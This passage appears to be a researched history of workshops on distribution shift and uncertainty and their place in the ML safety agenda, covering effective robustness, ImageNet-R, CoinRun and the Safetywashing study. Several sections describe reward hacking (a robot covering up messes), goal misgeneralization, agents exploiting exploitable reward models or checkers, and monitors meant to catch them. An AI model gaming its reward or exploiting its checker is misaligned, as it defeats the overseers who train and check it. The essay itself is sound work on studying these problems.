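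More accurate models tend to do better on any test, so a high score on shifted data doesn't by itself show robustness. Taori and colleagues gave the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted data but loses far more. To control for this, they fitted a curve β through 78 ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on shifted data from accuracy on the standard test. A model's *effective robustness* is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

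$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\bigr)$$

If ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy usually get 68% on the shifted set, a new model with the same standard accuracy that gets 71% has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

The curve fitted the ImageNetV2 results almost perfectly, and hardly any technique designed for robustness lifted a model above it. Robustness to synthetic shifts did not reliably predict robustness to this natural one. Across models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruption and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Training on much more data was the main exception, but the gains were small and inconsistent. One network trained with 300 million extra images reduced the drop from 8.6 points to 7.5, while another trained on the same images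 landed slightly below the curve.

A model can also gain effective robustness while becoming less accurate on shifted data. On video frames that people can barely tell apart, adversarially trained networks scored 6.7 points above the curve on average. But those based on ResNet-50, a standard design, were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without adversarial training. They had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the curve predicted very low accuracy on the shifted frames. Taori and colleagues therefore also required a model to be more accurate on shifted data than its untreated version, and few models passed both tests.

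*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced four new test collections. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. The second collection has shop fronts from Google StreetView, sorted by country, year and camera, the third has clothing seen from different viewpoints, and the fourth has 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. The paper also introduced DeepAugment, which creates extra training images by passing the originals through another network with deliberately altered weights. The table gives error rates in per cent on photographs and renditions of the same 200 categories.

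| Model | Photographs | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| with ten times the labelled data | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| with adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 |
| with AugMix (random mixtures of simple edits) | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| with DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8 | 58.7 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the error on renditions by more than ten points and left the error on photographs about the same, so ordinary accuracy can't explain the gain. The extra labelled data, which Taori and colleagues' results would have favoured, hardly helped. Every method that helped with artificially damaged images also helped with the blurry photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that ordinary accuracy strongly predicts accuracy under shift but doesn't fully determine it, and they explicitly said that this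 contradicted Taori and colleagues.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Taori and colleagues tested the same models on ImageNet-R and credited the combination with 11.2 points of effective robustness, so both groups accepted the main result. Taori's group had written that existing techniques gave little or no benefit on the natural shifts then available, but had not claimed that such techniques can't help. Hendrycks and colleagues also had results consistent with that finding. When the shop fronts were in France instead of North America, a ResNet-50's error rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and the best data augmentation method reduced it only to 55.4%. On the clothing images, most gains under shift followed gains in ordinary accuracy. Neither group found a method that worked on every shift. One plausible explanation is that distorting training images helps when the shift is in texture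 or sharpness but does very little when it is in architecture or fashion.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the argument beyond ImageNet in *Accuracy on the Line*, a poster at UDL that year. They found strong correlations between ordinary and shifted accuracy for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for estimating how objects are oriented, and for satellite and wildlife images from WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets in which the shift arises from real use. The correlations held across network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. They were weaker for some artificial image damage and for Camelyon17, the tissue images in WILDS, an awkward exception because workshop organisers often cite medicine as a reason for the research.

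Even a perfect correlation would not mean that accurate models are robust. If each extra point of ordinary accuracy adds roughly one point on shifted data, the drop between the two stays the same size. When the correlation holds, though, it is sensible to choose the model with the best ordinary accuracy for use on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that this can fail because noisy training data and many irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. Roughly, a model can fit wrong labels by giving weight to irrelevant features, which may do little harm until a shift changes those features. Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error in a simple linear model and gave the conditions on noise and features that make it large.

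Taori and colleagues' curve keeps people from mistaking accuracy for robustness. Adversarial robustness had a different measurement problem, since a defence can look strong merely because the attack used to test it was weak. Francesco Croce presented AutoAttack in a five-minute talk at UDL in 2020. He and Matthias Hein had made this error harder by combining several different attacks that need no tuning. If one attack fools a network on 30 of 100 images and another fools it on 25 of the rest, the network withstands both on at most 45, but a researcher who had run only the first would have reported 70. Croce and Hein took the idea to ICLR in 2021 with RobustBench, a standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

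### DistShift and PODS

The NeurIPS workshops on distribution shifts (DistShift) started from applications. *Connecting Methods and Applications*, the page for the first edition on 13 December 2021, gave the example of models that fail on patients from a different hospital. The organisers asked for cases from fields that machine learning researchers seldom discuss, such as education and conservation. They told authors that it was "not at all necessary" to propose a new algorithm, so a paper could simply describe a failure carefully. UDL's organisers had also listed applications, but as a setting for methods.

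UDL's organisers treated calibrated confidence as a goal in its own right, whereas DistShift's mentioned uncertainty estimation once, as one approach to robustness alongside causal inference and active data collection. Still, one of the four papers that DistShift's organisers featured dealt with uncertainty. It was a benchmark of Bayesian deep learning for detecting diabetic eye disease, co-written by Dustin Tran and Yarin Gal, among others. The 2022 call was nearly the same, and the workshop accepted 96 papers that year (NeurIPS, 2022).

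The Principles of Distribution Shift workshop (PODS) met at ICML on 23 July 2022, exactly a year after the last UDL. Its seven organisers thought "distribution shift" had too many meanings. In ICML's *Principles of Distribution Shift (PODS)* (2022), they asked which types of shift occur in the real world and which of them allow feasible generalisation. Label shift shows why the second question matters. If p(x | y) is fixed, a hospital can repair its model with unlabelled data, as above. If a lab changes its test so that a high reading now means good health, p(y | x) has changed, and unlabelled data may not reveal it, however much the hospital collects. UDL's organisers asked for methods that generalise to unseen inputs, but did not ask when such generalisation is possible.

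Several PODS speakers reported limits of existing methods. According to the abstracts from ICML, Shiori Sagawa presented a version of WILDS that added unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets, and existing methods for using such data failed to improve accuracy under shift, although they had worked on earlier benchmarks. Steinhardt tested whether common techniques for explaining a model's decisions can expose a hidden defect before a shift does, and found that they usually can't. Adarsh Subbaswamy used a healthcare example to show that protecting a model against the worst shift can lower its average accuracy.

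The organisers of ICML's *Principles of Distribution Shift (PODS)* wrote of "trustworthy predictions" but did not list uncertainty among their questions. Some of the workshop's papers did address it, including one with 24 authors, among them the UDL organisers Balaji Lakshminarayanan and Jasper Snoek and three founders of the BDL workshops. ICML's *Shift happens* (2022), which met the day before PODS, was the workshop that week closest to UDL's mixture of topics. Its organisers wanted to bring researchers on robustness and OOD detection together to build a shared set of tests for ImageNet models, and they included calibration among the properties to measure.

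Several researchers took part in more than one of these workshops. Sagawa gave an invited talk at UDL in July 2021 and opened DistShift that December (Sagawa, 2021, *Opening remarks*). Chelsea Finn sat on UDL's panel in 2021, spoke at DistShift five months later and, according to NeurIPS's *Workshop on Distribution Shifts*, helped organise the 2022 edition. Suchi Saria gave a keynote at UDL in 2019 and spoke at DistShift in 2021. Garg and Lipton, whose label-shift poster was at UDL in 2020, helped organise PODS.

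The overlap in names shows that some of the same researchers considered UDL a suitable audience for work on distribution shift before the topic had workshops of its own, but not that UDL gave rise to the two series. Neither group of organisers named UDL as a forerunner on its workshop's website. Sagawa and Lipton were working on distribution shift anyway, and anyone who organised a workshop on it in 2021 or 2022 would have found it hard to avoid people who had been at UDL.

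### Unfamiliar inputs after foundation models

Deciding whether an input is out of distribution requires knowing the training distribution. This is much harder for a model trained on a large part of the public web than for a network trained only on digits, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already run into the difficulty. A large network trained only on ImageNet had an error of 57.5% on ImageNet-R, while the same design pretrained on about a billion Instagram images had an error of 24.2%. But people post drawings and toys on Instagram, so the pretrained network may have seen many renditions. Without access to the training images, the researchers could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for that network.

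DistShift's organisers devoted the third edition, on 15 December 2023, to this subject. On the workshop's page, NeurIPS (2023), they reported that fine-tuned foundation models had the best results on several WILDS datasets, though a substantial gap remained between performance on familiar and shifted data. They also described two shifts instead of one, the first from general pretraining data to the data for a particular task, and the second from the task data to the data the model receives in use. Fine-tuning a model for the first shift can make it less robust to the second. For models that generate text, the unfamiliar input may be a kind of prompt that was rare in training. The organisers no longer mentioned uncertainty, but one of the six spotlight talks was about OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark for OOD detection that UDL's Yixuan Li co-wrote.

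It was still an open question in the programmes whether such models generalise or have simply been trained on more data. A second spotlight talk addressed whether the performance of CLIP, the image and text model discussed at UDL in 2021, comes mainly from similarity between its training and test images. In an abstract in another workshop's *Final program*, a speaker called CLIP's robustness on several difficult shifts unprecedented and described controlled experiments to find its cause. At ICLR in 2025, Fanfei Li and colleagues presented LAION-C, a test set for models trained at web scale. Its images are meant to be unfamiliar to these models, as those in older test sets may no longer be.

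Workshops on distribution shift have continued at several conferences. *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data*, held at NeurIPS in San Diego on 6 December 2025, combined distribution shift and adversarial robustness with strategic behaviour, such as users learning to game an algorithm. An ICLR workshop on monitoring deployed models, held in April 2026, drew 126 submissions. Its organisers listed uncertainty estimation alongside statistical tests as a tool for detecting data drift, a role fairly close to the one it had at UDL. The title of the 2022 workshop *Shift Happens* was reused at ICML in 2026 for a session on models that combine images and text, where one kind of input may change or go missing while the other stays the same.

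*Foundations of LLM Post-Training in Changing Environments* (2026), an ELLIS workshop scheduled for 12 and 13 December at NeurIPS in Paris, broadens the problem to include changes in objectives, feedback and evaluation standards as well as drifting data. In UDL's example, a picture of an 8 remained an 8 whatever scanner produced it. But users of a language model may no longer want a reply they wanted last year, so the correct output can change even when the input is the same.

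## How robustness and uncertainty entered the ML safety agenda

In June 2016, the month of the first Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop, distribution shift also appeared in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) as one of five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author, had helped to organise the workshop. Researchers rearranged the list several times over the next five years, and by 2021 robustness and predictive uncertainty had separate headings.

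### A cleaning robot and the unknown unknowns

Amodei and colleagues illustrated the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Its designers may give it the wrong objective, so that it knocks over a vase to finish faster, or covers up messes because it is rewarded for seeing none. They may know the right objective but be unable to check it often, since the robot can't ask people about every object it throws away. Learning can also go wrong when the objective is right. The robot might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or move to a factory and use strategies that were only safe in an office.

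Moving the robot to a factory is an example of distribution shift. Amodei and colleagues wanted the robot to recognise that its surroundings had changed and to behave robustly in them, the two aims that UDL's organisers combined three years later. They worried particularly about bad decisions that are "silent and unpredictable". A robot that can tell it is in a factory could stop and call someone, even if it doesn't know how to clean a factory. Uncertainty was therefore part of the safety problem from the start, though under the heading of robustness.

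Amodei and colleagues noted that distribution shift already had a sizeable literature, while side effects and reward hacking had much less. They also thought people could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence. Both points probably made it easier for ordinary machine learning researchers to see their work as relevant to safety.

According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (2016), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, had already recommended a $200,000 safety grant for Thomas Dietterich's project on detecting and explaining anomalies. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Dietterich then argued that AI was not yet robust enough for uses such as surgery and weapons, where mistakes can kill people.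 The address reached far more of the field than a workshop would.

Dietterich wanted systems to be robust to operators' errors, badly specified goals, cyberattacks, errors in their models of the world, and anything those models leave out. This is a much wider notion of robustness than UDL's. For example, a passenger might tell a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible, and a car that took this literally could break the law and kill a pedestrian. Amodei and colleagues would have called this a wrong objective, but Dietterich counted it as a failure of robustness.

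Dietterich was most interested in what models leave out, the "unknown unknowns". Nobody can list every condition for a car to start, one of which is that there is no potato in the tail pipe. A complete model would also be impossible to learn, because, roughly,

$$\text{error rate} \propto \frac{\text{model complexity}}{\text{training data size}}$$

A model ten times as complex needs about ten times the data to reach the same error rate, so every AI system has to act on an incomplete model. For UDL's digit-recognition network, a smudge that could be a 3 or an 8 is a known unknown, and a picture of a cat is an unknown unknown. In the 2019 call for papers on ICML's UDL page, the organizers used these two terms and asked for work on quantifying both.

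### Specification, robustness and assurance

Researchers at DeepMind divided the field differently, into problems of robustness and problems of specification. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small game worlds for testing reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect a reward. Each world also has a score for safe behaviour that the agent never sees. The problem is one of robustness if the agent behaves badly even though the reward matches this score, and one of specification if the two differ, because the designers rewarded the wrong thing. A post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018), added a third category, assurance.

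The safe machine learning workshop (SafeML), held at ICLR a few weeks before the first UDL, had specification, robustness and assurance in its title. On their website, its organisers described specification as defining the purpose of a system, robustness as designing it to withstand perturbations, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling it before and during operation. In ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, they wrote that they were interested in present problems and in those that more advanced systems might make worse.

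*ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) listed twelve topics, and neither calibration nor uncertainty was among them. The closest were "adaptation", which was listed under robustness and included recognising that a context is new, and "monitoring", which was listed under assurance. A researcher with a paper on out-of-distribution detection could reasonably have chosen either.

Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the organisers, reported that about 100 people attended and that one of the main goals was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. Only 5 of the 35 papers were about long-term safety or value alignment (getting a system to pursue what people actually want), and 14 of the other 30 were about adversarial examples. Many authors seem to have submitted robustness work they were already doing.

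One of the five long-term papers did use a method familiar from UDL. Kenton and colleagues found that combining several models helped agents avoid catastrophes in grid worlds they had not trained in. The panellists also saw a connection between attacks and alignment, since an agent that games its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for the reward function. But they warned that a solution to a near-term problem might not be general enough to solve the long-term one.

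The three categories also reached policymakers, through a briefing on AI safety from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University.

### Where the 2021 agenda puts each notion

A few months after the last UDL, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) proposed four headings instead of three. Its co-authors included Steinhardt and John Schulman, who had both co-written the 2016 list. *Robustness* is withstanding hazards, *monitoring* is identifying them, and *alignment* is giving systems safe objectives and having them pursue them. *Systemic safety* is reducing dangers in a system's surroundings, such as insecure software or poor decisions by the institutions in charge of it. The table shows which of these headings cover UDL's topics.

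| Topic | Heading | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance under distribution shift, especially in rare and extreme events | Robustness | Systems in open environments will meet events that their training data lacked |
| Adversarial robustness | Robustness | Attackers can get past networks that detect malware or intruders |
| OOD detection, as part of anomaly detection | Monitoring | Detectors can warn operators of hazards and reveal new kinds of misuse |
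| Calibration, including on unfamiliar data | Monitoring | People need to know when to trust a model and when to override it |

The reasons for monitoring concern the people who run the system. Hendrycks and colleagues compared them to the staff of a nuclear power plant or an air traffic control centre, an example Dietterich also used in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*. Such staff stop paying attention if there are too many false alarms. If one input in 10,000 is hazardous and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, operators will get about 100 false alarms for every real hazard. A detector that sounds 99% reliable may therefore be useless in practice.

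Calibration matters for a similar reason. If people can't tell when a model is likely to be wrong, they may defer to it too often and "cede too much control". Hendrycks and colleagues thought the greater challenge was calibration on data unlike the training data, where every method that Ovadia and colleagues compared had done worse.

The division between robustness and monitoring makes sense as engineering, because a robust system keeps working by itself, while monitoring lets a person step in. It separates two subjects that UDL had deliberately combined, but the agenda reconnects them under alignment. If the reward function is a neural network, training an agent to maximise it encourages the agent to find the network's errors, much as an attacker would. The reward network therefore needs adversarial robustness, and an anomaly detector might flag when the agent has started to exploit those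 errors.

*Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) illustrated anomaly detection with a new form of the UDL example, an image from outside a classifier's categories that the classifier still labelled with high confidence. The website of the ML Safety research community also lists anomalies and "Interpretable Uncertainty" under monitoring.

### The CoinRun experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues asked robustness researchers to look beyond classification at "competent errors", as when a digital assistant knows how to book a flight but books one to the wrong city. UDL had already hosted a poster on such errors, which ICML's July 2021 programme lists as "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning". Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) published the work as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They had met through the AI Safety Camp, a programme for new safety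 researchers, and they thanked Hendrycks for comments.

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, they placed it at random. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

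The agent still played skillfully in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues first called this an objective robustness failure, then adopted Rohin Shah's proposed name, *goal misgeneralization*. The training levels varied enough in other ways for the agent to learn to play well, but getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward, so the agent could not learn from them which goal was intended. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it.

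The researchers also checked which wrong goal the agent had learned. The agent had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave the highest values near the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers let the character pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

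To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward R, and the other is that it is following some fixed rule d that doesn't aim at anything:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

η is how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment but the first probability is, on average, higher than the second. In a small grid world, the probability of coming from a goal-directed agent was 99.99% for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location and about 7% for a path that got stuck. The calculation is impractical for much larger environments, so in CoinRun the goal has to be inferred from behaviour.

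The coin's position changed between training and use, which is a distribution shift in exactly UDL's sense. It is also an alignment problem, because the reward was correct and the agent still learned to pursue something else. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that fails by falling into a pit, because it can use all its skills. UDL's other methods may not help much. An OOD detector could flag a coin in the middle of a level, but only if it were sensitive to the coin's position and not just to new scenery.

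Later work confirmed the result and found ways around it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) includes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent avoided the failure by continuing to learn in the test levels without receiving any reward there. Both remedies are useful, but the first requires someone to guess that coin position might matter, and the second requires access to the new environment. These conditions are easy to meet in a game with one coin, but would be much harder to meet for an assistant with thousands of possible substitutes for what its users want.

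### The ML Safety workshop and its claim to be first

The ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022 took its four topics from the 2021 agenda, and its organisers referred authors to that paper for an overview. They included anomaly detection under monitoring, saying it had been useful for detecting agents that game their objectives. Their short description of monitoring did not mention calibration. The panel (recording on SlidesLive) included Sharon Li, probably the UDL organiser Yixuan (Sharon) Li.

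The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that explained how their work related to existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Authors had to engage with existing arguments about these risks or strategies for reducing them. No UDL call for papers had asked for a similar discussion.

To the organisers' knowledge, it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasise existential risks and discuss them explicitly. The two most obvious earlier candidates are SafeML and a workshop on aligned AI at NIPS in December 2017, which Steinhardt organised with four others. NeurIPS's *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* describes the 2017 workshop as covering agents that "hack" their reward functions, as well as robustness to distribution shift and adversarial data. The NeurIPS schedule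 lists talks on covariate shift and on adversarial robustness for aligned AI, the latter by Ian Goodfellow. The description mentions users and society but not extinction. SafeML's organisers wrote about long-term safety and more advanced systems, but they didn't name existential risk either.

The claim therefore seems right as worded, since it is about emphasis and explicit discussion, but the problems themselves were not new to such conferences. People at the workshop were discussing much the same technical questions in 2017, five years earlier, and some of them may well have had existential risk in mind.

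### Would better models solve these problems anyway?

Safety researchers could leave robustness and calibration to other researchers if both improve whenever models become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, asked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from twelve ordinary benchmarks, then correlated it with the models' scores on each safety test. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score. A positive correlation in the table means that more capable models did better on the safety test.

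| Test | Chat models | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, by root mean square (RMS) calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |
| Calibration, by Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| Hard examples selected to fool earlier models (ANLI for text, ImageNet-A for images) | 81.5% | 97.9% |
| Attacks computed from a network's gradients (GCG for text, PGD for images) | −28.4% | −41.8% |

The two rows on calibration look contradictory, but the Brier score also rewards accuracy. For a model's confidence C in its chosen answer, Ren and colleagues split it into two terms, where a(C) is how often the model is right at that confidence:

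$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a(C) - C)^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(C)\,(1 - a(C))\bigr]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time has a calibration term of zero and a refinement term of 0.24. Another that is always 80% confident but right 95% of the time is badly calibrated, with a calibration term of 0.0225 and a refinement term of 0.0475. Yet its Brier score, the sum of the two terms, is 0.07, which is much better than the first model's 0.24. Ren and colleagues recommended the RMS calibration error, the square root of the calibration term, for comparing different models. The Brier score is less misleading for comparing calibration methods on the same model.

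So the objection is largely right about ImageNet-A, a test that Hendrycks had helped to create, but wrong about calibration and deliberate attacks. Turning base models into chat models made calibration worse, raising the RMS error by 11.5% on average. The ImageNet-A result fits the strong correlations that Miller and colleagues had found under natural shifts. A gap between ordinary and difficult images may remain, but the result is still a good reason for safety researchers to work on other problems. Ren and colleagues did not test anomaly detection, one of UDL's main subjects, so their study leaves open whether the objection holds there.

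The chat models included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far behind the models of 2026, so the correlations may have changed. Ren and colleagues recommended rechecking them as training methods develop. They also warned that researchers have an incentive to present ordinary work as safety research to attract grants. The prizes at the ML Safety workshop could have created the same incentive, although authors had to argue in writing that their work was relevant to safety.

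Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind rejected the division behind the objection. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he compared robustness to keeping a bridge standing, which is part of building the bridge rather than a side project. This is a good argument that robustness matters, but it also implies that companies have a commercial reason to work on it, which gives some support to the view that it needs no special help from safety researchers.

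*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a stronger reply from the safety research non-profit FAR.AI, presents evidence that systems can be superhuman and still easy to exploit. Its example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of KataGo's computing power, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. Go should be a favourable case for the defender, because a Go program's purpose is to withstand an opponent.

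Adversarial robustness matters for alignment because many proposals use one AI system to train or check another. If the checker is exploitable, the system under training may learn to exploit it instead of doing what people want. The researchers guessed that there was a 20% chance of someone solving adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance of someone solving it afterward, and a 35% chance that no one ever will. They conceded that greater capability often does improve robustness. They were also more enthusiastic about alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable components than about further work on robustness, which had made only modest progress despite a lot of attention. Their argument therefore supports the importance of UDL's problem more than UDL's usual approach to it.

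### From image benchmarks to advanced AI

Another objection is that most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers, which have little in common with an AI system that writes software or plans. Ren and colleagues partly answered this by finding that calibration had a similarly weak relation to capability in image and chat models, and that the gradient attacks behaved similarly in both. They concluded that work on images can provide insights about language models.

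That seems fair for deciding which problems are likely to persist. It is weaker evidence that a particular solution will transfer, which the SafeML panel had doubted. A method for calibrating the probabilities of ten digits doesn't provide a way to score a page of text. Hendrycks and colleagues had recognized this in 2021, when they called for models that assign calibrated confidence to whole sentences and paragraphs, and for attacks less artificial than tiny changes to pixels.

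The two fields had still not merged by 2025. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches particular causes of distribution shift with particular safety problems. In some cases a method for handling the shift also achieves a safety goal, and in others the definitions are close enough for researchers to adapt methods in either direction. It aims to encourage closer collaboration between what it treats as two research communities, nine years after Amodei and colleagues put distribution shift on their list. Uncertainty research was in a similar position in 2026, when even the epistemic intelligence workshop at ICML listed AI safety as a separate topic.
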